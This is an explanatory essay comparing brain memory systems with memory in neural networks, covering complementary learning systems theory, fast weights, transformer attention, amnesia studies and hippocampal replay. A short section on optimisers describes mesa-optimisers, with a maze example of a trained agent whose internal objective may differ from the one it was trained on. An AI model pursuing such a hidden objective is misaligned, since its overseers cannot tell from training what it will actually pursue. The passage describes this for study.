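# Brain analogies for neural networks with external memory: how far they hold

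## Memory systems in brains and in neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units and the connections between them. Training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection. In most networks the weights then stay fixed, so they hold no record of what the network processes later. Some networks can keep such a record in an external memory, which is separate from the trained weights and which the network writes to and reads from while it runs. This memory may be a table of records or a small second network whose own weights change during use.

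People who build and review these systems often explain them by comparing them to the brain. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in large language models (networks that generate text by predicting the next word), pairs a model's trained weights with the neocortex, searchable stores of outside documents with the hippocampus, and the persistent notes and plans of AI agents with the prefrontal cortex. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It argues that a component does not become an artificial hippocampus merely by taking part in retrieval, and calls its own comparison "functional and experimental rather than anatomical". Whether a pairing holds depends on what the parts do and how similar they are claimed to be.

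### The brain's side

The neocortex is the folded, six-layered sheet that forms most of the surface of the human brain. It builds up semantic memory, the general knowledge extracted from many experiences, and stores much of the memory that lasts for years. *Common oscillatory mechanisms across multiple memory systems* cites studies in which disrupting a neocortical site impaired memory for the specific content that site represents.

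The prefrontal cortex, the part of the neocortex behind the forehead, is central to working memory, which keeps information available for seconds while a person uses it. Researchers once placed working memory wholly within this region, but *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* describes a wider network that includes sensory pathways. Researchers also disagree about how the region holds an item. Older models rely on neurons that keep firing for as long as the item is held, but *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of work on monkeys and humans, cites evidence of excellent memory performance without continuous firing.

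The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, learns fast, sometimes from a single exposure. It supports episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Much of the early evidence came from the patient known as HM, who could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides. Many memories depend on the hippocampus only temporarily and come to rely more on the neocortex over time, which neuroscientists call systems consolidation.

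The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons beneath the cortex that learn which actions bring reward and help select among them. One cluster, the striatum, supports skills and habits. In *Basal ganglia role in learning rewarded actions and executing previously learned choices*, Mulcahy, Atwood and Kuznetsov (2020) simulated the circuit on a simple choice task. Connections from cortex to striatum learned the rewarded option first. Direct connections within the frontal cortex then strengthened until the striatal ones became redundant, but when the reward moved to the other option, the basal ganglia were again responsible for the switch. *Working, declarative and procedural memory in specific language impairment* describes a proposal that the basal ganglia also help control memory by acting as a gate that determines when new information enters prefrontal working memory.

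Dopamine neurons in the midbrain influence how connections in the striatum and elsewhere change. On the standard account, they signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. A positive error strengthens the action that led to it, and a negative error inhibits that action. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports recent experiments in which the amount mice learned from each pairing of cue and reward rose in proportion to the time between rewards, so fitting more pairings into a fixed period produced no extra learning. This complicates the standard account because most dopamine-based learning algorithms assume that more pairings produce more learning.

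The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain, monitors the state of the body and starts behaviour that corrects it. It contains cells that respond to temperature, to the saltiness of the blood and to nutrient levels. Brainstem nuclei sit closer to the organs and regulate breathing, heart rate and food intake. These regions also matter for learning. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* (Leopold and Averbeck, 2022) describes the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon (the upper forebrain, which includes the cortex and most of the basal ganglia) as its student. The hypothalamus drives a young animal to explore, and through the dopamine system it provides feedback when an action satisfies a need. The writer Steven Byrnes uses a similar division, with a "steering subsystem" of largely innate hypothalamic and brainstem circuits. *Construction of complex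 memories via parallel distributed cortical-subcortical iterative integration* notes that lesions of the mammillary bodies, which are part of the hypothalamus, impair spatial memory, so the hypothalamus does more than supply motivation.

### Old cortex, new cortex and what lies beneath

The hippocampus is anatomically part of the cortex, though writers often list it among the subcortical structures because it lies folded under the temporal lobe and works closely with subcortical regions. It belongs to the archicortex, an older type of cortex that has three layers rather than the neocortex's six. In the embryo, the hippocampal formation grows from the medial pallium, part of the tissue that forms the cortical mantle, and most of the neocortex grows from the dorsal pallium next to it.

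Murray, Wise and Graham (2017), in *Representational specializations of the hippocampus in phylogenetic perspective*, trace the hippocampus to the earliest vertebrates, which lived more than 520 million years ago and already had a homologue of it (a structure with the same evolutionary origin). Goldfish also have a homologue, and damage to it significantly impairs their ability to reach a remembered place in a maze from a starting point they have never used. The six-layered form of the neocortex is recent, but *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* reports evidence that the neocortex also has precursors at the dawn of vertebrate evolution, so "old hippocampus, new neocortex" is only a rough guide.

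The distinctions between cortical and subcortical regions and between neocortex and hippocampus divide the brain in different places. The first groups the neocortex with the hippocampus, and separates them from the basal ganglia, hypothalamus and brainstem. The second divides the cortex itself, and is the one used in complementary learning systems (CLS) theory, in which the hippocampus learns single experiences fast and the neocortex learns general structure slowly. Byrnes draws his line much lower, at the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evidence that the hippocampus learns faster than the neocortex is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that innate circuits train the cortex.

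### Where a network keeps information

Networks can hold information in five places, which differ in how long the contents last and in what changes them.

| Store | How long the contents last | What changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Slow weights | Indefinitely | Training, or deliberate editing after training |
| Activations | Usually one pass through the network; a recurrent network carries some of them forward | Every new input |
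| Context window | Until the text outgrows the window or the session ends | Each new word or word fragment adds an entry |
| Fast weights | Until later writes overwrite them, decay erases them or the system resets them | An update rule that runs during use |
| Table of records | Until a person or program deletes or replaces a record | Explicit write operations |

The slow weights are the connection strengths learned in training. Activations are the numbers the units compute from a particular input. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, and this recurrent state keeps a compressed trace of earlier inputs. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes many such states as long-term memory because, though small, they can carry the influence of a very long sequence.

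A context window is the stretch of recent input that a language model can consult directly, and it often draws comparison with short-term memory. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the model turns each word or word fragment into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It adds the key and the value to a growing store. It then compares the current query with every key in the store, converts the similarities into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs the average of the values under those weights. With the keys up to step t as the columns of a matrix Kₜ and the values as the columns of Vₜ, the output is

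yₜ = Vₜ softmax(Kₜᵀqₜ).

The model compares each item with every earlier item, so the total computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Designers therefore limit the context window, and the model cannot access anything outside it. *Learning to Remember* (2026) treats the stored keys and values as working memory, and as long-term memory only if the system saves them and reuses them in a later session.

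Fast weights are connection strengths that change during use, in response to the current input. Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s that one network, with slow weights, could learn to write the fast weights of another. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give the simplest version, which uses the same queries, keys and values as a transformer but stores them in a single matrix W of constant size:

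Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ, yₜ = Wₜqₜ.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, the matrix formed by multiplying each number in the value by each number in the key. If the key is (0, 1, 0), writing the value v to an empty matrix puts v in the second column, and a query equal to the key reads v out. Writing the same pair twice leaves 2v in that column, so the query returns 2v instead of v. A refinement called the delta rule prevents this error by writing only the difference between the desired value and the value already there.

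A context window and fast weights are closely related. Without the softmax, the transformer's output is Vₜ(Kₜᵀqₜ), which equals (VₜKₜᵀ)qₜ, and VₜKₜᵀ is the sum of the outer products of all values and keys so far. A growing list of past items and a matrix of fixed size therefore produce identical outputs. With the softmax, the transformer retrieves individual items much more precisely, while fast weights can process a sequence of any length with the same amount of computation at each step.

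A table of records is separate from the network's own computation. It may hold documents, database rows or lists of numbers with keys attached, and a program can add to it without changing any weights. Zhoubian and colleagues distinguish such a store by its independent interface for reading and writing. A transformer's stored keys and values are not a separate memory by that test, even though the computer keeps them in a table, because the architecture dictates every access. The large lookup table in Engram, a recent design, is not external memory either. It is filled during training and does not change afterwards, so it has the same lifetime as slow weights.

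### Optimisers and learners

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of options for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. The definition concerns the system's procedure, not its result. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only its designer searched through options.

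The base optimiser is the training process that sets the slow weights. This is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on training examples. The resulting network, such as one that labels photographs, need not optimise anything itself.

An inner learner is a learning process that a trained network carries out while its slow weights stay fixed. Irie and Gershman point to a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many different curve-fitting problems, giving it the correct answer for each input one step late. The trained network could then fit a new curve from examples alone, with changes only to its activations.

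A mesa-optimiser is a trained network, or part of one, that has learned through training to search for options that score well on some objective. For example, a network trained by gradient descent to win a board game is a mesa-optimiser if it comes to generate candidate moves, predict where each leads and pick the one with the best internal score. If its engineers had built the search in by hand, it would be an ordinary optimiser. The internal score may also differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective may be to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which. They add that "mesa-optimiser" refers to the algorithm the network runs and does not imply a small agent inside it.

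Inner learners and mesa-optimisers overlap but are not the same. A network that keeps a running average of its inputs learns their mean during use without searching for anything. The game-playing network searches at every move but may retain nothing afterwards.

### Same function, same mechanism, same anatomy

A comparison between a brain structure and a network component can be a claim about function, mechanism or anatomy, and these claims differ in strength. The two share a function if they do the same job, a mechanism if they do it by the same steps, and an anatomy if corresponding parts have corresponding positions and connections.

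Similarity in function is the easiest to test. Researchers can give a brain and a network the same kind of task, check whether they succeed and fail under similar conditions, and see whether removing the memory component takes the ability away.

Good performance on a task does not show that two systems share a mechanism. In an experiment that Murray and colleagues review, turtles learned to swim to the one platform of four that held food. Removing the homologue of the hippocampus impaired them, but after a few sessions they compensated by steering until the view matched the remembered positions of particular objects, instead of using a map-like representation. When the experimenters released lesioned and intact turtles from new starting points, only the turtles with lesions did poorly. Support for a shared mechanism has to come from tests like this one, in which different procedures produce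 different results, or from recordings and interventions inside the system.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) is an example of internal evidence. It develops the idea that the hippocampus stores keys, which address content held in the neocortex, based on linked findings: cortical activity from the original experience reappears at recall, the reappearance depends on the hippocampus, and recall fails without it. A network would share this mechanism if its fast store held only keys, another component held the content, and disabling the store stopped that component from returning to its earlier state, but not merely because it retrieved content quickly and accurately.

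Biologists compare anatomy by gene activity and relative position. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* reports that the medial cortex of turtles and geckos expresses Prox1, a gene that marks maturing cells in the dentate gyrus, a subregion of the mammalian hippocampus. A zone next to it resembles the dentate gyrus's neighbour in mammals. Together, these observations support descent from one ancestral structure. An artificial network has no such ancestry, so a claim of anatomical similarity can mean at most that its layout reproduces the brain's, with a counterpart for each subregion and its main connections, which inspecting the wiring would settle.

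Shared anatomy does not guarantee shared function. Rodent research led investigators to expect that the macaque hippocampus would serve spatial memory in general, but monkeys with lesions confined to it perform normally on the standard test, in which they reach for a remembered spot on a tray. They are impaired when they must walk back to food in an open field. Murray and colleagues report that intact monkeys usually meet the criterion on this task after delays of 20 to 30 minutes, while monkeys with lesions fail it after two minutes.

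Comparisons based on function are also so easy to draw that they can conflict. Jia and colleagues liken the slow weights to the neocortex. Irie and Gershman suggest that the fast weights correspond to the brain's changing synapses, and that training the slow weights corresponds to evolution, which shaped the molecular machinery of learning. Each comparison is reasonable as a description of function, but at most one could be right as an account of mechanism.

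A database lookup and human recall can serve the same function while having little else in common. A program supplies a customer number, and the database follows an index to the row with that number and returns an exact copy. A person who hears a former colleague's name and remembers a dinner with her has also gone from a cue to stored information. A test that scored only whether the right information came back would give both the same mark. But the database needs the right key, whereas a person can start from half a name or a smell and recover the rest, an ability that memory researchers call pattern completion. Human recall also reconstructs an event rather than copying it, so it can be wrong in ways that a copied row cannot. No part of the database corresponds to a region or cell layer of the hippocampus, and *Perspective* (2026), a review of content-addressable hardware, acknowledges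 that nobody has found in the brain the kind of memory that a computer has, in which a program reaches each item by its numbered location.

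## Why a learner may need a fast store and a slow one

HM lost most of his hippocampus but kept memories from long before the operation. If the neocortex can eventually hold memories without the hippocampus, why do they not go there directly? And why can the move take 15 years or more, as some cases of amnesia suggest? McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, treated these as questions about design. Their answer, which became CLS theory, came from the successes and failures of artificial neural networks.

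### One cause for generalisation and interference

The problem appears even in a single unit with two weights. The unit multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, so its output for an input x is w · x. Suppose it has learned to output 1 for the input A = (1, 0), with weights w = (1, 0). The next input is B = (0.8, 0.6), and its overlap with A is A · B = 0.8.

Before any training on B, the unit outputs 0.8 for it, entirely because B overlaps with A. If A stands for a robin, B for a canary and the output for whether the bird can fly, this is a good prediction about a new bird.

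Now suppose the correct answer for B is 0. The delta rule, applied here to a single unit, adds the error multiplied by the input to the weights. The error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, so one full correction gives

w = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

The answer to B is now exactly 0, but the answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.36. This loss of 0.64 equals the size of the error on B multiplied by the overlap. If the codes for A and B were orthogonal, meaning their overlap was zero, learning B would not change the answer to A. But the unit's first guess about B would then have been 0, whatever it had learned about A. The overlap therefore produces both the useful guess and the loss on A.

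The weights (1, −4/3) would have been a better solution because they give 1 for A and 0 for B, but the single correction did not reach them because it used only B. If training keeps alternating between corrections for A and B, the loss on A after each correction for B shrinks from 0.64 to 0.41 and then 0.26. By the tenth round it is about 0.01. This is interleaved training, in which a learner sees new items mixed with old ones.

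### The 1995 simulations

McClelland and colleagues showed what interleaving can achieve by rerunning a network that Rumelhart had described in 1990. Its input was the name of a living thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and it had to activate every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". Each name had its own input unit, so the network had to learn any resemblance between, for example, a robin and a canary in a layer of eight intermediate units.

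Gradient descent changed the network slightly after every example, over 500 passes through the full set. After 25 passes the grouping was essentially random, with the oak closer to the canary than to the pine. By 200 passes the network had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. It was then trained on what kind of thing a sparrow is, with the old examples mixed in, and its code for the sparrow became similar to those for the robin and canary. As a result, it gave correct answers about what a sparrow can do wherever the answers for those two birds were the same, without any training on those questions.

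Networks of this kind did badly on a different task, learning two lists in sequence. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained one on a list of arbitrary word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then on a second list that paired the same first words with new second words, such as locomotive–banana. People who learn two such lists forget the first gradually, and can still recall more than half of it once they have mastered the second. The network forgot almost all of the first list before it gave any correct answers from the second. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and Ratcliff independently made essentially the same point in 1990.

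Word lists have little structure to preserve, so McClelland and colleagues also tested interference in the network that had learned about living things. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In one condition they repeatedly presented the penguin facts alone. In the other they added these facts to the original training set and kept training on all of it, at the same learning rate.

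The network learned about penguins much faster when it trained on them alone, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish can do everything a penguin can, but its answers about other birds became much worse. When the penguin facts were interleaved with other examples, the network eventually learned them with hardly any disturbance to the rest of its knowledge. This took longer because the network had many other examples to process and learned less from each presentation of the penguin.

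### Why the slow learner must be slow

Interleaving alone does not require small steps. The two-weight unit reached its solution with full corrections because its two targets were exact and compatible. McClelland and colleagues give two reasons why a learner has to change its weights gradually when its targets are inexact or conflict.

First, each experience is only a sample. Consider a connection whose weight should come to equal the average product of the activities, aᵢ and aⱼ, of the two units it joins. A simple rule moves the weight towards each new observation:

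Δw = ε(aᵢaⱼ − w).

With the learning rate ε set to 1, the weight records only the latest observation. At 0.01, it reflects an average over roughly the last hundred. A learner may need many more observations to detect a faint regularity. McClelland and colleagues cite a model of the developing visual system that had to sample about 8,000 input patterns to find the right direction for its weight changes.

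The second reason is that, in a network with several layers, the best change to one connection depends on the strengths of the others, which are changing at the same time. Gradient descent calculates each change as if the other connections were fixed, so large simultaneous changes can undo one another.

Neither reason requires the learning rate to stay constant. The best way to estimate an average from a stream of observations is to move the estimate 1/n of the way toward the nth observation, so the steps are large early on and small later. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the neocortex may likewise learn faster early in life.

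### What the fast store adds

A learner that needs many repetitions cannot act on a single event. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. The animal should avoid the place from then on, without having to meet the lion again. Large weight changes could force the event into the slow network, but they could also damage what the animal knows about harmless species. CLS theory proposes that a second system stores the event at once, in a form that does little harm to other memories.

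The second system avoids the damage through pattern separation, which gives similar experiences dissimilar codes. In the two-weight example, it would store A and B as (1, 0) and (0, 1) even though they are similar. According to the theory, pattern separation in the brain happens mainly through the dentate gyrus, which selects a distinct set of active neurons in CA3, another subregion of the hippocampus, for each experience. McClelland and colleagues point out that the fast store itself needs such codes because it has to keep each memory for a long time while it adds new ones. With overlapping codes, it too would suffer catastrophic interference.

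Separation makes retrieval harder, because a later cue rarely matches the original experience exactly and the hippocampus could give it a different code. Pattern completion addresses this problem. Storing an experience strengthens the connections among the neurons active at the time, so when a cue reactivates some of them, they activate the rest. Connections back to the neocortex then restore the corresponding activity there. McClelland and colleagues assume that the hippocampus stores a compressed sketch of that activity rather than a full copy, and that connections shaped by earlier learning fill in the detail.

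Replay lets the fast store train the slow learner. A system may encounter A today and B next month, but if its fast store has recorded A, it can replay A while the slow learner is adjusting to B. The slow learner, which in the brain is the neocortex, then makes small changes in response to a mixture of experiences, even though they happened one after another.

The 1995 simulations support only part of this account. In their simulations of memory loss after brain damage, McClelland and colleagues treated the hippocampus as a black box that supplied training examples, rather than building a network for it. They also assumed that older material continued to reach the cortical network at the same rate whether or not the hippocampus was intact. The results show that a slow network can absorb new material if something keeps supplying the old, but they don't show that a fast store could supply it.

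Replaying recent events would not be enough to protect knowledge whose original episodes have faded from the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues consider several sources for the missing examples but leave the question open. The hippocampus might replay everything it still holds, or only memories related to the new one. Alternatively, the neocortex might generate activity that fits what it already knows, without faithfully reproducing any past event.

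### The 2016 revision

In the original theory, replay mainly brought new experiences into the neocortex. Kumaran and colleagues propose that it also changes how much each experience counts. Suppose a child has met 99 friendly dogs and one that attacked. A learner that weighted every meeting equally would give the attack a weight of 1 per cent. If the hippocampus replayed the attack ten times for each replay of a friendly meeting, its share would rise to about 9 per cent. The slow learner would then overestimate how often dogs attack, but it would give more weight to a rare event that matters. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that this process could go too far, and suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder repeated reactivation may make one terrible event dominate.

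Kumaran and colleagues also proposed that the hippocampus contributes to generalisation, which the original theory had attributed to the neocortex. People who study the pairs A–B and B–C can often work out within the same session that A and C are related. The hippocampus contributes to this ability, and one session seems too short for gradual cortical learning. In REMERGE, a model by Kumaran and McClelland, the hippocampus stores the two pairs separately but feeds its output back in as a new cue, so A retrieves the first pair and the B in that pair retrieves the second. Competing models hold that the hippocampus combines overlapping pairs when it stores them. Kumaran and colleagues judge that the evidence is insufficient to choose between these accounts, and that both processes may occur.

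The third change concerned how fast the neocortex can learn. Experiments had found that rats with relevant prior knowledge could learn new associations in a single trial and, two days later, no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. In a 2013 study, McClelland returned to the network that had learned about penguins and taught it about a new bird. The network learned quickly and without disruption when the bird could fly, like the birds it already knew, but learning was slow and needed interleaving when the bird could swim but not fly. The original penguin demonstration had therefore shown interference under unfavourable conditions, with new information that conflicted with what the network knew.

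The two-weight unit shows why agreement reduces interference. If the correct answer for B had been 0.9, the error would have been only 0.1, and the answer to A would have moved from 1 to 1.08. But a single unit cannot reproduce the other result, which is that McClelland's layered network made larger weight changes for the consistent bird than for the inconsistent one at the same small learning rate. Kumaran and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis in which the speed of learning in such a network depends on what it has already learned and how well the new information fits. They therefore describe cortical learning as "prior-knowledge dependent" rather than simply slow.

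### When consolidation does harm

Both versions of the theory treat transferring knowledge to the slow learner as desirable, as long as it happens without interference. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that too much transfer can make a learner's predictions worse. McClelland, who was not involved in the study, told Nautilus (*The Usefulness of a Memory Guides Where the Brain Saves It*) that their work "addresses aspects of generalization" his own group had not considered in the 1990s.

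The model has three parts. A "teacher" network represents the environment and turns inputs into outputs, usually with some random noise. A "student", representing the neocortex, learns to predict those outputs through gradual weight changes. A "notebook", representing the hippocampus, stores each example immediately under a sparse random code and later replays it to the student. In the main simulations, the student had 100 inputs, and the notebook stored 100 examples in 2,000 units, with 5 per cent of the units active for each example.

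When the teacher had no noise, more replay kept improving both the student's memory of the examples and its predictions for new inputs. With moderate noise, the student's memory of the examples kept improving, but its predictions improved at first and then got worse because it had begun to fit the noise in those examples, which is called overfitting. In a very noisy environment, any consolidation could make predictions worse. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that consolidation should stop when more of it would harm generalisation. The notebook still holds the examples, so the system can recall details that the student never learns.

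In this account, whether the neocortex should learn a relationship depends on how predictable it is. Sun and colleagues imagine a girl's day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that strawberries taste sweet, but not that her father's shirt happened to match their colour. She may still remember the shirt, but that memory would always depend on the hippocampus. Arbitrary facts can also qualify for consolidation into the neocortex if they are reliable. Nothing about Paris explains why it is the capital of France, but the fact will still be true the next time she needs it.

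An output can be unpredictable even without noise. A student that can represent only straight-line relationships will miss part of a curved one, and the part it misses acts like noise during training. The same happens when an output depends on something the student cannot observe. Whether an experience should be consolidated therefore depends on what the learner can represent and observe, as well as on noise in the world.

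The model also shows when a second store is useful. Sun and colleagues compared the full system with a notebook alone and with a student alone that saw each example only once. The notebook alone predicted worst, because a new input with many features is almost always far from every stored example. The full system outperformed the student alone by the most when there were as many stored examples as weights for the student to learn. With too few examples, or very noisy ones, neither could learn much. With abundant data, the student no longer needed a notebook. In noisy environments, unlimited replay caused the worst overfitting at the same amount of data that made replay most useful.

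To apply the stopping rule, a system must estimate how predictable an experience is. Sun and colleagues show that it could keep a few stored examples out of training and stop when its errors on them began to rise. It could also estimate predictability from its initial speed of learning, which is higher when the environment is more predictable. They do not expect the brain to set examples aside, and their theory does not identify the biological mechanism that would regulate consolidation. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure predictability in an arbitrary experiment. Their explanation of why amnesia differs between studies therefore rests on plausible assumptions about how predictable each task was.

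*Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* proposes instead that consolidation favours memories the learner has reinforced repeatedly. The two accounts often agree, because reliable relationships tend to recur, but they make different predictions about a falsehood that someone hears every day. Sun and colleagues predict that it should consolidate less than a rare statement from a trustworthy source, although they accept that a brain using frequency as a rough guide to reliability would get this wrong. An experiment that varied repetition and reliability independently could test which has more influence on consolidation.

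### Whether one learner could manage alone

Engineers can also reduce interference by protecting the weights that matter for earlier learning. In the two-weight example, freezing the first weight after the unit has learned A leaves only the second free to change. Training on B then moves the second weight to −4/3, and the unit gives both correct answers without replaying A. This works because A does not use the second weight. If the unit had learned (0.8, 0.6) first, that item would have depended on both weights, and freezing only one would not have fully protected it.

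A more general method allows only combinations of weight changes that leave the old answers unchanged. The learner then needs information about its earlier inputs, or at least about which changes would affect its answers to them, so it still keeps a record of the past in another form. The method also has limited capacity. Once a unit with two weights has learned two independent items, no further change is allowed. Protecting old answers can also hinder useful revision. In the penguin simulation, interleaving worked partly because the network could adjust its codes for similar animals to fit the new one in.

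A larger network can use longer codes, which reduces interference between unrelated items. Two random unit-length codes have a typical overlap of about 0.1 if they contain 100 numbers, and about 0.01 if they contain 10,000. Size does less to separate related items. A network generalises from robins to canaries because their codes overlap, so a correction that applies only to one will still affect the other.

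Another way to reduce interference is to make the codes, or the weight changes, sparse, so that each item affects only a few connections. Several researchers had done this successfully by 1995. McClelland and colleagues accepted that it worked but cited French's finding that it removes much of a network's ability to use shared structure. This loss matters because most knowledge is partly regular and partly arbitrary. In the word "pint", for example, only the "i" has an unusual sound. A system that stored "pint" separately from other words would have to learn the sounds of the "p", "n" and "t" again.

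When a learner can keep all its training data, the simplest solution is to shuffle the data and train on the mixture. Kumaran and colleagues observe that engineers often train deep networks this way. The saved dataset serves the purpose that CLS theory assigns to replay, even though no part of the network resembles a hippocampus.

A separate fast store is one good way to deal with interference, but these alternatives show that it is not the only one. The case for it is strongest when a learner has experiences one after another, must act on some of them after a single exposure, cannot store everything, and needs to generalise from limited data.

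### Two ways of learning and where they might sit

For such a learner, the argument requires fast learning with codes that overlap little, gradual learning with codes that reflect similarity, and some way for the first to train the second. Different speeds alone would not be enough. If every connection in the two-weight unit had a fast part and a slow part, the fast part would still confuse A with B unless it used different codes for them. But the argument does not require two separate organs. The mathematics does not specify the distance between cells that use different codes, so they could lie side by side in the same region.

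McClelland and colleagues allowed some flexibility in which parts of the brain learn fast and which learn slowly. They noted that some fast learning, such as associating a taste with later sickness, takes place outside the hippocampal system, and suggested that the regions around the hippocampus might learn at an intermediate rate. Another theory holds that the neocortex stores the content of a new memory immediately and the hippocampus only links the pieces. McClelland and colleagues found that they could reconcile this theory with their own by moving the boundary between the fast and slow systems. The outer layers of the neocortex, which exchange connections with the hippocampal system and appear to use sparser codes, might belong to the fast system, and the deeper layers to the slow one.

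## What brain studies say about the two-store theory

CLS theory's claims about biology require biological evidence, because an argument about what a learner needs does not establish how the brain works. This evidence comes from studies of brain damage, recordings of brain activity and, in rodents, experiments that switch the cells involved in a memory on or off.

### Amnesia and the age of a memory

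Hippocampal damage severely impairs the formation of new memories of events. All the rival theories are consistent with this, but they differ on how the damage affects memories formed before it. If these memories gradually come to rely on the neocortex, the damage should erase recent ones and spare old ones, a pattern called temporally graded retrograde amnesia.

Some patients fit the two-store theory. Bayley, Gold and colleagues (2005), in *The Neuroanatomy of Remote Memory*, measured the brain damage of eight people with impaired memory. Five had damage limited mainly to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the cortex around it. They performed normally when tested on remote events in their own lives. Critics objected that such patients told thin, fact-like stories and that the tests were too crude to detect a loss. Kirwan, Bayley and colleagues (2008), in *Detailed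 recollection of remote autobiographical memory*, responded with a newer method, the Autobiographical Interview, and again reported detailed recollection.

Miller, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Human hippocampal CA3 damage disrupts both recent and remote episodic memories*, used the same interview and found the opposite. They compared 16 healthy people with 16 patients in whom a rare autoimmune inflammation had shrunk the CA3 subregion by an average of 29 per cent. Participants described events from five periods of their lives, and scorers counted details that reflected re-experiencing a particular event separately from general facts and comments. The patients gave fewer event details than the healthy participants for every period from age 11 to the past year, a range that reached back about 50 years before their illness. Within that range, the loss was no smaller for older memories. The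 patients' memories from before age 11 were intact, as was their ability to supply general facts.

The damage may not have been as selective as the title suggests. The patients' CA1, the subregion that carries much of the hippocampus's output, was also about 16 per cent smaller on average, though not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. Connections among other regions involved in remembering were disrupted too, and the extent of this disruption predicted how well patients recalled events. *Network-wide abnormalities explain memory variability in hippocampal amnesia*, a study of patients with the same type of illness, also found poor memory for remote personal events. In that group, shrinkage of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, statistically accounted for the whole effect of hippocampal shrinkage. An old memory might therefore be stored outside the hippocampus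 and still be hard to recall because hippocampal damage has disturbed the wider network.

The gradient is also less regular than the standard account implies. In *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, Ketonis, McClelland and colleagues (2024; this McClelland is not the CLS theorist) re-analysed published data on patients whose amnesia had a definite starting date. They excluded periods when a patient could no longer form memories properly, because a memory that was never stored cannot be lost. In one well-known set of results, HM did better on older material, but his poor scores were for the years after his operation, which this rule excludes. His scores for earlier years showed no retrograde amnesia.

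In studies that tested knowledge decade by decade, 68 per cent of the data, weighted by the number of patients, did not fit the standard pattern. Sometimes the gap between patients and healthy people narrowed for older material only because the healthy people did worse on it. The standard pattern was more likely after damage to the hippocampus or temporal lobes, where the theory predicts it. But many of the tests used famous faces and public events. People encounter these repeatedly, so such tests are poor measures of memory for a single episode.

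In animal experiments, researchers can control exactly how old a memory is. Kim and Fanselow found in 1992 that hippocampal damage abolished rats' recently learned fear of a place where they had received shocks, but spared older fear. The result influenced the original CLS paper. In *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, Sutherland (2026) reports that his laboratory tried for decades to find this difference between recent and older memories in rats, but never found it reliably. In one experiment the rats received up to 12 shocks, compared with 15 in the original, and even a four-month wait before the damage did not protect the memory. Sutherland notes that the original lesions destroyed much less than half of the hippocampus. He suggests that they may have disrupted the stabilisation of memories in the surviving tissue, which would affect only recent memories and so make it look as if older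 ones had moved to the neocortex.

In Sutherland's laboratory, learning sessions spread over several days produced a memory that survived hippocampal damage, whereas the same number of sessions in rapid succession did not. Reminders spread over time had a similar effect, so old memories could appear more resistant because they have had more reminders. These results fit the CLS claim that learning outside the hippocampus builds up through repetition. However, the experimenters supplied the repetitions, so the results are not evidence that hippocampal replay can protect memories in the same way.

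### Replay during sleep and rest

The evidence for replay comes mainly from place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton recorded groups of these cells in three rats during spatial tasks and during slow-wave sleep before and after. Cells that fired together during a task were more likely to fire together in the sleep after it than in the sleep before it. Later recordings showed that the order of firing can also recur.

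Replay often coincides with ripples, short bursts of high-frequency activity in the hippocampus. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes evidence that disrupting ripples immediately after learning impairs later spatial memory. In a 2009 experiment, Girardeau and colleagues trained rats to learn which arms of a maze held food. While the rats rested after training, the researchers interrupted their ripples with brief electrical pulses. Control rats received similar pulses outside ripples and learned the maze better, so the stimulation alone could not explain the impairment.

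These experiments show that activity during ripples contributes to lasting memory, but they don't show that it does so by training the neocortex. Interrupting ripples could also prevent the hippocampus from stabilising its own connections. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* points to evidence that such stabilisation within single regions is part of consolidation. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (Park and Kaang, 2026) reviews experiments in which the timing of ripples became more closely linked to that of spindles, a rhythm of the sleeping brain, after learning. Disrupting this link impaired recent as well as remote fear memory. If the disruption had only impaired transfer to the neocortex, recent memory should have stayed largely intact, because it could still rely on the hippocampus.

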